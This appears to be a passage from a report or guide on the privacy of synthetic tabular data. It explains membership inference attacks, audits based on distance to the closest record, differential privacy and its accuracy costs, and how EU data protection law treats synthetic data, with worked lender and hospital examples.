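
Researchers call the comparison generators shadow models. Suppose the highest income is above $500,000 in 60 of 100 files from generators trained with the surgeon's record, and in 5 of 100 files from generators trained without it. If the lender's file includes an income of $700,000, the attacker would guess that she applied.

The true positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. In this example, the rates are 60 percent and 5 percent, measured over repeated tests for one person, whereas most experiments measure them across many people. An attacker can lower the false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone, but will miss more members. A test that flags people at random has equal rates, so finding 10 percent of members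 at a 10 percent false positive rate is no better than chance.

The result also depends on what the attacker has access to. In a black-box attack, the attacker has the synthetic data but not the generator. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the generator and can test it directly on a person's record. With a diffusion model, for example, the attacker adds noise to the record and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise. The errors tend to be smaller for records in the training data.

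How much a generator memorizes depends partly on how many records it is trained on. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, a student course project, Cheng and Bahmani (2025) attacked TabDDPM, a diffusion model they had trained on the Taiwanese credit card data. At a 1 percent false positive rate, they identified 5.7 percent of the training records. When they trained the model on fewer than half as many rows, to match a smaller dataset, they identified 94.4 percent. They had white-box access to the model and trained their attack classifier on a fifth of the records, labeled by whether each was in the training set, so a real attacker would probably do worse. But the comparison suggests that the risk is greater for a hospital with a few thousand patients than for a card company with millions of customers.

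### Why unusual people are most exposed

A membership test works only if one person's record changes the output enough to notice. Suppose the lender's 8,000 training applicants earn $40,000 on average. Replacing an average applicant with one who earns $42,000 raises the average by 25 cents, while using the surgeon as the replacement raises it by about $107. Even $107 would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between samples, but the surgeon is also the highest earner in the file, and she may be the only person with her combination of occupation and district. A generator that takes the range of incomes from its training records will extend that range to include hers.

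Stadler and colleagues found that two generators leaked information because the software read each column's range and list of categories directly from the real records. A synthetic file could therefore contain a category or value that would have been impossible without one particular person's record.

Their study, whose final version appeared in 2022, was the first to measure how much privacy people gain when an organization publishes synthetic data in place of the originals. It used hospital records from Texas and the Adult census data. In each dataset, the researchers tested five people chosen at random and five chosen because they had rare categories or extreme values. They trained three generators without special privacy protection on 1,000 records at a time: a Bayesian network, CTGAN, and a simple method that draws every column independently. For each person they calculated

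privacy gain = 1 − (true positive rate − false positive rate)

A gain of 1 means the synthetic data did not help the attacker at all. A gain of 0 means the attacker could always tell whether the person's record was in the training data, as with the original file.

The people chosen at random had gains close to 1. But when the attacker compared simple summary statistics, four of the five unusual Texas patients had gains below 0.8 with all three generators. For one of them, the gain with CTGAN was below 0.005, so the attacker was right almost every time.

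It was hard to predict who would be exposed. Drawing each column independently should have been the safest method, because it discards the links between columns. In the Adult data, its lowest gain was 0.64 against an attacker using summary statistics but below 0.32 against one using correlations, and the most exposed person was different in each case. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a list of unusual patients, drawn up in advance, to know who is at risk.

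The researchers studied only ten people per dataset and picked half of them because they looked vulnerable, so the study can't show how common such exposure is. But it shows that one person can be almost completely exposed even when average protection is good.

Stadler and colleagues also concluded that synthetic data offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymization. They based the traditional method on an NHS England procedure that removes rows with rare categories and caps extreme values. *Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper with the same short title, argues that the comparison put synthetic data at a disadvantage because the generators received the outliers uncapped. This criticism of the comparison is fair, but it does not change the finding about what happens when the outliers stay in. Capping also discards information. If the lender caps income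 at the level that 95 percent of applicants fall below, the surgeon becomes an ordinary high earner, and the synthetic data can no longer show how people like her repay. This loss would matter more in fraud detection and rare-disease research, which focus on unusual cases.

### An open contest on bank data

The best public measurement of these attacks on financial records comes from a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organization, ran from December 2024 to February 2025 (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*). The competition used the Berka dataset, which contains about a million transactions by some 5,300 clients of a Czech bank.

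The organizers trained diffusion models on samples of the transactions. For each model, entrants received a list of real transactions, half of which had been in its training data, and had to estimate how likely each one was to have been included. They could practice on 30 shadow models of each type, for which the organizers supplied the correct answers. Two of the four tracks used models trained on the transaction table alone, and the other two used models also trained on linked tables from the same database. The organizers ranked entries by the share of training transactions they identified at a 10 percent false positive rate.

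| What the attacker had | Tables | Members found by the winner | Members found by the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | One | 25% | 22% |
| Synthetic data only | Several, linked | 23% | 20% |
| Synthetic data and the model | One | 46% | 39% |
| Synthetic data and the model | Several, linked | 35% | None named |

Random guessing would give 10 percent in every row. One team, Tartan Federer, won all four tracks. In the last track, the organizers named no runner-up because the other entries did not do significantly better than guessing.

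These results suggest that making data synthetic is not enough to make them private. They also give the lender a reason not to share its generator, because the winner in the single-table tracks scored 36 percentage points above chance with access to the model and 15 without it.

The contest is less informative about which generators are safe. Most entries attacked TabDDPM. The few that also attacked TabSyn, which compresses each record and runs the diffusion process on the compressed version, scored higher against TabDDPM. German and colleagues found 20 percent of members when attacking TabDDPM and 15 percent when attacking TabSyn in their own tests. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn memorizes less or researchers have spent less time on attacks that suit it.

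The lower scores for linked tables are also poor evidence of safety, because nobody in the contest had found a good way to exploit the links. Entrants in those tracks had everything the single-table entrants had, plus more tables. They could have done at least as well by ignoring the extra tables if the generators had leaked equally. *Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) reports that the winner did ignore them, and that attempts to use them often made attacks worse.

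### How likely is it that a flagged person is a member?

An attacker cannot judge how far to trust any one flag from a 25 percent hit rate alone, because that also depends on how many of the candidates are members.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates and a test that matches the winning black-box result, finding 25 percent of members at a 10 percent false positive rate. If half the candidates are members, as in the contest, the test correctly flags 1,250 people and wrongly flags 500. A flag is right 1,250 times out of 1,750, or 71 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of candidates are members, the test correctly flags 25 people and wrongly flags 990, so a flag is right 2.5 percent of the time. The general rule is

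odds of membership after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The ratio here is 2.5, so a flag multiplies the odds by 2.5 whatever the starting point.

The lower base rate is realistic for an attacker who knows little. If the lender trained its generator on 8,000 people from a city with 800,000 adults, then 1 percent of the city's adults are in the training data. An attacker who already knew that someone had applied would start from a base rate of 80 percent, because the lender trained on 8,000 of its 10,000 applications. A flag would then be right 91 percent of the time, but the attacker would learn almost nothing of value because they already knew about the application.

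These figures support the view that membership attacks overstate the practical risk. The contest's conditions also favored the attackers, who had complete records to test, knew which type of generator they faced, and received shadow models labeled with the records used to train them. Ward and colleagues consider such help implausible when an organization releases a linked database. An attacker would need a second database of the same kind, and organizations often release synthetic data because comparable real data are unavailable. A shadow-model attack also requires training many generators, and training one that Ward's team studied took 48 hours on an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip.

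A weak flag can still do harm, so this view is only partly right. Suppose 10 percent of a bank's customers have defaulted, and a generator was trained only on their records. A flagged customer then has a 22 percent chance of having defaulted, up from 10 percent. An employer who acted on the flag would treat many people unfairly, including the 78 percent of flagged customers who never defaulted.

Attackers can also require stronger evidence before flagging a record than the contest's scoring did. In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) applied the Tartan Federer method to synthetic California census records generated by TabDDPM. Using only the synthetic data and a separate sample of real records, the attack found 35 percent of members at a 10 percent false positive rate and 25 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. At the stricter rate, each flag multiplied the odds of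 membership by 25. If 1 percent of candidates were members, about 20 percent of flags would be correct, eight times the share with the contest result.

An average can hide people who are far more exposed than others. The contest's 25 percent could mean that every member was slightly easier to spot than a non-member, or that the attacker always recognized a sixth of the members and guessed at random about the rest. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) argues that such concentrated failures matter more than average results and that privacy audits should look for them. The Texas patient whom CTGAN exposed is an example of such a failure.

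A successful membership test can also signal other leaks. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) studied models that fill gaps in records of electricity use. They tried to infer whether use had peaked during a hidden period, which in a household's data could indicate when someone was at home. Their inferences were right 78 percent of the time overall and 90 percent of the time where the membership test gave a strong signal. These models do not generate synthetic datasets, but the same memorization could cause both kinds of leak in models that do.

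Hit rates from membership tests are therefore a poor estimate of how many customers will be harmed, but they are much better as evidence that a generator has retained something about individuals. The lender should treat a successful attack as a reason to hold back a release. If an attack fails, someone else may still find a better one.

### Many records about one person

Contestants had to judge whether single transactions were in the training data, but the average client in the Berka dataset has about 190 transactions, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose 100 transactions gave independent evidence, and each multiplied the odds that a client was in the training data by 1.05. Together they would multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, which would raise a 1 percent chance to 57 percent. Real transactions are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

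*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, September 2025) measured this effect in forecasting models, not in synthetic data. The researchers trained the models on brain-activity recordings from 20 hospital patients and, separately, on the electricity use of 20 households. Each series supplied 14,881 overlapping records. To test whether a person's data had been used in training, they scored each of that person's records for signs of membership in the training set and multiplied the scores.

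With the more accurate of two forecasting models, one attack found 7.4 percent of the individual brain recordings at a 0.1 percent false positive rate. When the researchers combined each patient's records, the same attack flagged all 20 patients and none of the 20 outsiders in all five runs. An audit of single records alone would have badly underestimated the risk.

The perfect score came from favorable conditions. Each run included only 20 outsiders, so the lowest false positive rate above zero that it could measure was 5 percent. The attacker had also trained its shadow models on random halves of the same 40 people being tested. When the shadow models were trained on other people's data, the best attack identified 42 percent of the patients, and the best result for the households fell from 73 to 13 percent. The attacks also got weaker as the number of people in the data grew. A bank that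 trains on thousands of customers should expect a success rate well below 100 percent, but it should still test for attacks on whole customers as well as on single transactions.

Linked tables create a similar problem. A bank's database might have separate tables for customers, accounts and transactions, and a generator trained on all three can leak information through the links between them. Ward and colleagues built an extreme example in which every customer in the training data had 100 transactions and every customer outside it had one. The customers' own details followed the same distribution in both groups, so tests that looked only at the customer table did no better than guessing, while counting transactions separated the groups perfectly.

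Their attack needs only the synthetic database and its layout. A neural network learns to summarize a customer and all the linked rows as a short list of numbers, and the attacker measures how close a real customer's list is to the nearest synthetic customer's. The researchers trained three generators on 1,000 people or households at a time from each of three databases. On California census data and a generator called RelDiff, their attack identified 15 percent of the training records before making its first mistake, while the best single-table attack identified none. On airline customer data and another generator, ClavaDDPM, their attack identified 17 percent and the best single-table attack 7 percent.

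The base-rate problem applies even to an attack that makes no mistakes in testing. The RelDiff attack wrongly flagged none of 1,000 outsiders, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of candidates were members, about a third of its flags would be correct. A real attacker would also struggle to choose the threshold, because the researchers found it by looking at who the outsiders were.

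Results varied between databases too. The attack found essentially nothing against RelDiff on the airline data. A third generator, RealTabFormer, leaked little through its links on any of the databases, partly because it reproduced those links badly. On the airline data, it scored 0.06 out of 1 for matching the number of rows linked to each customer.

The attack by Ward and colleagues requires all of a person's linked records. In May 2026, Mahyar and colleagues showed that an attacker with only one row about the target can still benefit from links. The attacker needs linked records about other people, perhaps from a data breach at a similar institution, and uses them to train some shadow models on the target table alone and others on that table joined to related ones. The membership signal is usually clearer in the joined version. The attacker then trains a neural network to predict the clearer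 signal from the weaker one and applies it to the target's single row.

| TabDDPM generator trained on | What the attacker had | False positive rate | Members found without links | Members found with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech bank transactions | The model | 10% | 39% | 57% |
| Czech bank transactions | The model | 1% | 27% | 39% |
| California census | Synthetic data only | 10% | 35% | 42% |
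| California census | Synthetic data only | 1% | 25% | 29% |

The paper's headline improvements, of up to 53 percent for an attacker who has the model and 22 percent for one who has only synthetic data, are relative. The 22 percent improvement is a rise from 35 to 42 percent in the share of members identified. The practical gain for an attacker without the model is modest. If 1 percent of candidates are members, using the links at the 1 percent false positive rate raises the chance that a flagged candidate is a member from about 20 to 23 percent.

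The choice of generator made a larger difference. Against TabSyn, attacks with full access to the model stayed close to chance on all three databases that Mahyar and colleagues tested, with or without the links. They suggest that compressing the records first removes much of the detail about individuals, but they have not tried attacks designed for compressed data. Until someone does, a bank can say that TabSyn resists the known attacks, but not that it protects customers.

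## Which privacy tests and protections work?

An organization can test synthetic data for leaks after producing it, or use a generator that limits how much any person's record affects the output. The most popular test, distance to closest record (DCR), measures how close synthetic records are to real ones.

### How the distance test works

For each synthetic applicant, the lender finds the most similar person in the training records and measures how far apart the two are. A typical formula puts all numerical columns on the same scale, measures the differences between the two people's values, and adds 1 for each categorical column, such as occupation, where they differ.

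Some synthetic applicants will resemble real ones by coincidence, because real people resemble one another. The usual pass rule therefore uses a holdout set to show how much closeness to expect. It compares the two sets of distances at the 5th percentile:

DCR₅(synthetic, training) ≥ DCR₅(holdout, training)

Suppose 5 percent of the lender's 2,000 holdout applicants lie within 0.20 of a training record. A file of 8,000 synthetic applicants passes if no more than 5 percent of them, or 400, lie that close.

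The file could pass this rule with 300 exact copies of real applicants, as long as fewer than 100 of the other 7,700 records fell within 0.20. Many analysts therefore also count identical matches, but that count would miss copies whose incomes had been changed by a dollar. A third common measure divides the distance to the nearest real record by the distance to the second nearest. A low ratio suggests that a synthetic record is close to one isolated person.

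Another version of DCR reports the share of synthetic records that lie closer to the training set than to the holdout set. Analysts have to adjust this share for the sizes of the two sets. With 8,000 training and 2,000 holdout records, a generator that memorized no records would score about 80 percent. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), an August paper on generating tables with language models, subtracts that expected share and uses the remainder as its risk score.

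Distance tests take little computation, are easy to explain, and require no assumptions about who might attack the data. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from the synthetic data company Gretel, describes distance to closest record (DCR) as widely used in industry and research. Several well-known papers on diffusion models for tables offer it as their only evidence of privacy.

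### What the distance test misses

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, May 2025) compared the DCR test with membership inference attacks. The study used three generators (a Bayesian network called BayNet, CTGAN, and a method that draws every column independently) on three datasets, producing more than 10,000 synthetic files across the nine combinations. In seven of the nine, every file passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that added the other two measures. Failures were most common for BayNet on UK census data, where 12 percent of files failed the stricter test and 1.1 percent failed the DCR test.

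The researchers then attacked 100 unusual people in each combination. For each person, they trained 1,000 shadow models, then tried to distinguish 500 files made with that person's record from 500 made without it. In most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizable share of the targets, and above 0.8 for some. With 500 files on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so chance does not explain these results.

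Ordinary people were exposed too. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in the training set for BayNet on the Adult data, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every file had passed the privacy test. Failing the test was no more informative than passing it, since attacks on the UK census data worked equally well whether or not the researchers excluded the files that had failed.

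All 20 synthetic files from the diffusion models TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test, but the attack that won the MIDST contest could still identify members, the records used to train the models. Using only the synthetic data, it identified more than 5 percent of members without a false positive on most files, and more than 10 percent on some. With access to the model, it identified more than 20 percent on every TabDDPM file and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM files. Each test included only 200 records from outside the training data, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, but even then a 10 percent hit rate would be far above chance.

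Distance is the wrong measure for some privacy risks. Only one person in the Adult data has "Holland-Netherlands" listed as their native country. When Yao and colleagues trained CTGAN on data that included this person, 92 percent of the synthetic files contained that country, compared with none when they left the person out. Anyone who finds the value in a file therefore knows that this person's record was in the training data.

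The distance test misses this because country is only one of 15 columns. A synthetic record with the Dutch label can differ from the real person in age, occupation and every other column, so it is not even the closest synthetic record to that person. The lender could prevent this leak by merging rare categories before training. But it can't list every combination of values that might identify someone, and an attack model can learn combinations that nobody thought to check.

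These experiments favored the attacker, who knew the generator and had plenty of similar data. The training set in the full Adult test was also small. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller training sets tend to leak more, although the correlation was weak. The lender's 8,000 applicants might therefore be less exposed, but the lender could not determine this from the distance test.

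### The case for cheap tests

The best argument for DCR is that it detects blatant copying quickly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2026, first released in December 2025), Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues tested privacy measures by deliberately creating leaks. When they replaced a growing share of a file with real training records, DCR rose roughly in proportion, from near 0 to 1. It also rose to about 0.5 when they trained RealTabFormer, a language-model generator, until its error on unseen data had doubled. DCR took 83 seconds to run on their census data, while the slowest attack took 93 minutes.

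DCR also tracked the simulated attacks closely, so Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest favoring it for its speed and stability. But they tested only attacks that work without access to the generator, and several of those also rely on distance or similarity. Such measures could agree with one another and still miss the leaks Yao's team found. Several members of Plasencia Palacios's team work for Aindo, which develops a synthetic data generator.

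One of them, Sebastiano Saccani, also co-wrote a paper that is much less favorable to DCR, *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, May 2026). *ReMIA* tested 11 generators on three datasets and counted the combinations in which each measure detected a leak in every repetition. DCR did so in 3 of 33 combinations. A shadow-model attack on the most unusual person did so in 19 of the 21 that the team had the resources to test.

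The paper's own measure, ReMIA, detected a leak in 24 of the 33 cases. Its simplest form splits the real data in half and trains a generator on each half to produce two synthetic files. A classifier learns to tell these files apart and is then used to predict which half each real record came from. If its predictions are better than chance, the synthetic files must contain traces of particular people in the real data.

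The table gives average scores on the Adult data, with 1,000 training records. A DCR score above 0.5 counts as a leak, and the other columns are AUCs. PrivBayes is a differentially private version of BayNet, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

| Generator | DCR | ReMIA | Attack on a typical person | Attack on the most unusual person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
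| Synthpop | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CTGAN | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

DCR correctly flags BayNet, the worst case, but it passes PrivBayes at ε = 1,000, where the attack on an unusual person succeeds almost as well. ReMIA does better, but across all the datasets its scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the attack on the most unusual person. A hospital could use ReMIA to detect that a generator memorizes records, but not to measure how exposed its most unusual patient is.

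*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) still relies on the distance between records but improves the statistics. It uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small observations, to calculate how unlikely a synthetic record is to lie so close to a training record by chance, then repeats the calculation for the test set. A synthetic record that is suspiciously close to the training set but not to the test set gets a low score. Because PRIVET scores each record rather than the whole file, a hospital can see which records to investigate.

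In a test on human genetic sequences, the researchers copied segments of training data into a tenth of the artificial records. When the copied segments made up at least 20 percent of a record, PRIVET found about as many of the altered records as an older method, with fewer false alarms. On images, it reported no leaks when there were none. The researchers did not report results for loan or patient tables, and they say a good score does not certify privacy. A distance-based method could still miss the Dutch label.

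A lender can therefore use DCR as a first check. A failure means something is probably badly wrong with the file, but a pass rules out little more than large-scale copying.

### Testing by attack

An audit by membership attack measures something a real attacker could do, and it can measure the risk to one person, but it takes a lot of computation and data. Scassola's team trained a generator 1,200 times for each attack that used shadow models, compared with twice for ReMIA and once for DCR. The attacks also required extra data, 20 to 74 times the size of the training set. If each training run took 48 hours, as it did for one generator of linked tables, auditing a single person would take more than six years on one chip. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new synthetic data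 every week from billions of records. That company could never finish such an audit before its next release.

Attacks that use only the synthetic file and a separate sample of real records take much less computing time. Synth-MIA is a free software library with 13 such attacks. Running the full set on a rented cloud machine took about three minutes per file on average and ten at most. Ward's team ran them on output from nine types of generator trained on 48 datasets. The share version of DCR had a correlation of 0.225 with the best attack's AUC, so differences in DCR accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in risk.

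No attack was best on every file. Gen-LRA, the most successful, had the highest AUC on 25.4 percent of the files, so an auditor who used it alone would have understated the risk on the rest. Ward and colleagues recommend running many attacks and reporting the worst result. Gretel's method, as Steier and colleagues describe it, instead averages the results of many simulated attacks into a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". A file could then get a good grade even if one attack succeeded and ten failed, although a real attacker needs only one successful attack.

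Reporting only the most successful attack's result overstates the privacy risk when the holdout set is small. Suppose an audit includes 50 outsiders and counts the members who score higher than all of them. On average, a useless attack would appear to identify about 2 percent of members without a false positive, and the best of ten independent useless attacks would appear to identify nearly 6 percent. An auditor therefore has to choose the attack on one set of people and measure its success on another.

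An audit can also fail because the attack software does not work. *CoRTeC* (November 2026), which proposes a new way to release synthetic tables, guards against this with a positive control. It passed off 900 real training records as synthetic to check that its four attacks would detect an obvious leak. Without such a check, a result near chance could mean either that the file is safe or that the attack is broken.

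Even a well-run audit gives only a lower bound on the risk. If an attack finds 20 percent of members, at least that share is exposed. If every known attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Audits that use little computing power leave out attackers who know which generator the lender used. Ward's team considers such attackers unrealistic because the lender can keep its choice secret, but many organizations use one of a few public packages, and an attacker could try each.

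### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy sets its limit in advance, so it doesn't depend on which attacks people have invented. Let M be the whole procedure that turns real records into a synthetic file. Let D and D′ be two sets of training records that are identical except that one includes a certain person. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

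P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. At ε = 1, including someone's record can then make any outcome at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. In the earlier surgeon example, a synthetic income above $500,000 was 12 times as likely when her record was in the training data. Under pure differential privacy, that ratio is possible only if ε is at least ln 12, or about 2.5.

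By Bayes' rule, seeing the file can multiply an observer's odds that someone was in the training records by at most the same factor, e^ε. If the observer starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, those odds can rise to 2.72 to 1 (73 percent) at ε = 1 and to 2,981 to 1 at ε = 8.

| ε | Maximum change in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
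| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | × 55 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 8, the formal guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain, but an attacker may not be able to achieve this in practice. With PrivBayes at ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker's belief to rise from 50 percent to more than 99.99 percent, yet the attacks in Scassola and colleagues' experiment did little better than guessing. The guarantee gives an upper bound on the risk and an audit gives a lower bound, so the true risk lies between them.

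An audit can also set a lower bound on ε. With pure differential privacy, the true positive rate of a membership test cannot exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. An attack that finds 25 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate therefore implies that ε is at least ln 25, or about 3.2, apart from sampling error. If the vendor had promised ε = 1, this result would indicate an error in the software or in the stated guarantee.

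Most practical systems set δ slightly above zero, which allows a small chance of a worse leak. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published each of the lender's 8,000 real applications with probability 1/8,000 would qualify, and it would publish one complete application on average.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a bank protects single transactions at ε = 1, a client with 190 transactions, the average in the Czech bank data, is guaranteed only a limit of ε = 190, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. The limits also add up across repeated releases, so five synthetic files from the same customers, each with ε = 1, have a combined limit of ε = 5. But once a generator has been trained with differential privacy, drawing more records from it does not weaken the guarantee, because the new records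 depend on the customers only through the protected generator.

### How the noise enters

Some generators, including PrivBayes and AIM, calculate statistics from the real records, add noise to them, and build synthetic data that match the noisy versions. AIM repeatedly chooses the statistics most worth measuring. If the lender counts defaulters in a district, adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the lender can achieve pure differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so at ε = 1 the published count would typically be off by one or two.

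Neural generators usually add noise during training. At each step, the software calculates how every record in a small batch would change the model's parameters. It clips each change to a maximum size, sums the clipped changes, and adds random noise before updating the model. Clipping limits how much the surgeon's record can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. GovTech Singapore's guide *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* explains that developers tune the noise to the chosen ε and δ, and that the protection doesn't depend on assumptions about how an attacker behaves.

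### What the protection costs

Privacy protections can make forecasts much less accurate. In the credit card experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the strongest privacy setting removed more than two-thirds of the forecast's advantage over guessing, which left the model too weak for a bank to use in deciding who gets a loan.

The choice of generator matters as well as the noise. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tried AIM and PATE-GAN, a GAN with differential privacy, at ε values from 1 to 100. They judged that neither produced useful data, and the generators' privacy scores barely changed with ε. At ε = 100 the formal limit on privacy loss is meaningless, so the noise required by a strict guarantee can't be the whole explanation for the poor data. Low attack scores for these generators are also weak evidence that differential privacy worked, because data that don't resemble real people reveal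 little about them.

Privacy noise distorts statistics most for small groups. Suppose the lender publishes default rates for two groups whose sizes are already public. One has 200 defaulters among 2,000 borrowers and the other has 2 among 20, so both rates are 10 percent. The table shows the typical error from sampling and from privacy noise, in percentage points. The last column assumes that the lender has to publish 50 such tables and splits a total ε of 1 equally among them.

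| Group size | Sampling error | Privacy noise, one table | Privacy noise, 50 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 354 |

If one group is 100 times smaller than another, the sampling error in its estimated rate is ten times larger, but the privacy noise is 100 times larger. With 50 tables, the large group's rate is roughly usable, while the noise in the small group's count is more than three times the size of the group. Generators can reduce this error by borrowing patterns from similar groups, but the synthetic data then make the small group look more typical than it is. In 2022 Ganev and colleagues reported that differentially private generators cause larger losses for small groups. A hospital that uses such a generator to protect its rarest patients may therefore get data that no longer describe those patients accurately.

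The noise also damages tails, because differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a result, and rare extreme values have a large influence. To publish the average loss on its 8,000 loans, the lender first has to cap the loss on each loan, say at $500,000. One borrower can then change the average by at most $500,000/8,000, or $62.50, and the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about $88. One borrower can change the average of the 80 worst losses by up to $6,250, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about $8,800. The cap also reduces any larger loss to $500,000. Raising it to $5 million would preserve more of the tail but multiply the noise by ten.

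Records that follow people over time are even harder to protect. If the lender publishes how many customers paid late in each of 24 months, one customer could change all 24 counts. Protecting that customer at ε = 1 requires 24 times as much noise per month as publishing a single month, with a standard deviation of 34. That is tolerable if 400 customers are late each month, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the same customers stay late, which requires counts for pairs and longer sequences of months. Those counts are smaller, so the noise distorts them more. The generator for the FCA's money-laundering dataset avoided this problem only by leaving out such sequences.

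The fund has less need to accept these drawbacks, because adding noise to protect individual trading days would distort the data for the 25 worst days without protecting any person.

### When the guarantee is only as good as the software

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, and a programming error can break the guarantee without visibly changing the output. An audit is one of the few ways to detect such an error, and a result from Ward's team warrants one. On the ten datasets where attacks on PATE-GAN worked best, the strongest attacks identified an average of 19 percent of members without a false positive, even at ε = 1.

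If the guarantee held and δ was negligible, an attack that finds 19 percent of members should have a false positive rate of at least 19/2.72, or 7 percent. With hundreds of outsiders, the chance of seeing no false positives would be tiny. But some of the holdout sets may have been small, and selecting the best attack on the ten worst datasets exaggerates the result. The researchers also used the same split between members and outsiders in all five runs, so a chance difference between the two groups would not average out. The finding could reflect faulty code or the way they measured it. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ganev and others on benchmarking, auditing and debugging PATE-GAN.

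Averaged across all 48 datasets, PATE-GAN also did little better than a generator with no privacy guarantee. The strongest attack had an AUC of 0.536 against PATE-GAN at ε = 1 and 0.538 against that generator, N-Flow, compared with 0.594 against RealTabFormer. Low leakage on known attacks therefore does not require differential privacy. If the code is correct, the guarantee adds protection against attacks that nobody has tried.

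In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help organizations judge software that claims to offer differential privacy. The guidelines list "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems. When it announced the guidelines, NIST gave the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and said that a lack of standards makes such promises hard to compare.

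The guidelines also contain a warning that synthetic data made without differential privacy "may be susceptible to privacy attacks". Tumult Labs quotes this warning in *Generate accurate, realistic synthetic data with an unmatched privacy guarantee*, a page promoting differentially private synthetic data. The attacks on BayNet, CTGAN and TabDDPM are consistent with the warning. However, products labelled differentially private are not necessarily safe. PrivBayes at ε = 1,000 has a formal guarantee but exposed an unusual person almost as badly as BayNet did.

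*CoRTeC* combines a formal privacy guarantee at ε = 2 with membership attacks and a test of distance to the closest record (DCR). The training records lay slightly farther from the synthetic records than the holdout records did, so there was no sign of copying. At ε = 2, a pure guarantee would still let an observer's belief that a person's record was used rise from 50 to 88 percent. Someone deciding whether to share a file of people who defaulted would have to judge whether that limit is strict enough, because the tests can't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

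## What does the law require of synthetic data?

A lender that shares a synthetic file has to know whether data protection law still applies to the file. Once the lender uses a model trained on the file to make forecasts, it must also follow any rules on models and treat real applicants lawfully. Few of these laws mention synthetic data, so most of the requirements come from general rules.

### Is synthetic data personal data?

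The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, and the UK has its own version. The definition does not depend on whether a computer generated the record, so a synthetic file is exempt only if it is anonymous.

Training a generator on 8,000 loan applications counts as processing personal data, even if the output is anonymous. The lender needs a legal basis for the training, such as a legitimate interest that applicants' interests do not override, and must normally tell applicants about it. A hospital needs a further justification because health data is one of the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. These requirements do not apply to a generator built only from an expert's rules or to one trained on the fund's returns.

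A legal analysis from CPRD (2023), a UK service that supplies patient records to researchers, described an "orthodox" approach among regulators, which is to presume that models and synthetic data made from personal data are still personal until someone shows that they have been effectively anonymized.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a similar view of trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract those data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant. Developers have to document their evidence, including tests against known attacks, and regulators judge each case separately. A lender's generator is one such model, and it might not be anonymous even if the synthetic file it produces is, because attackers find more people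 when they have the generator as well as its output.

The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. A regulator can penalize the training, but if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the earlier breach should not affect that use.

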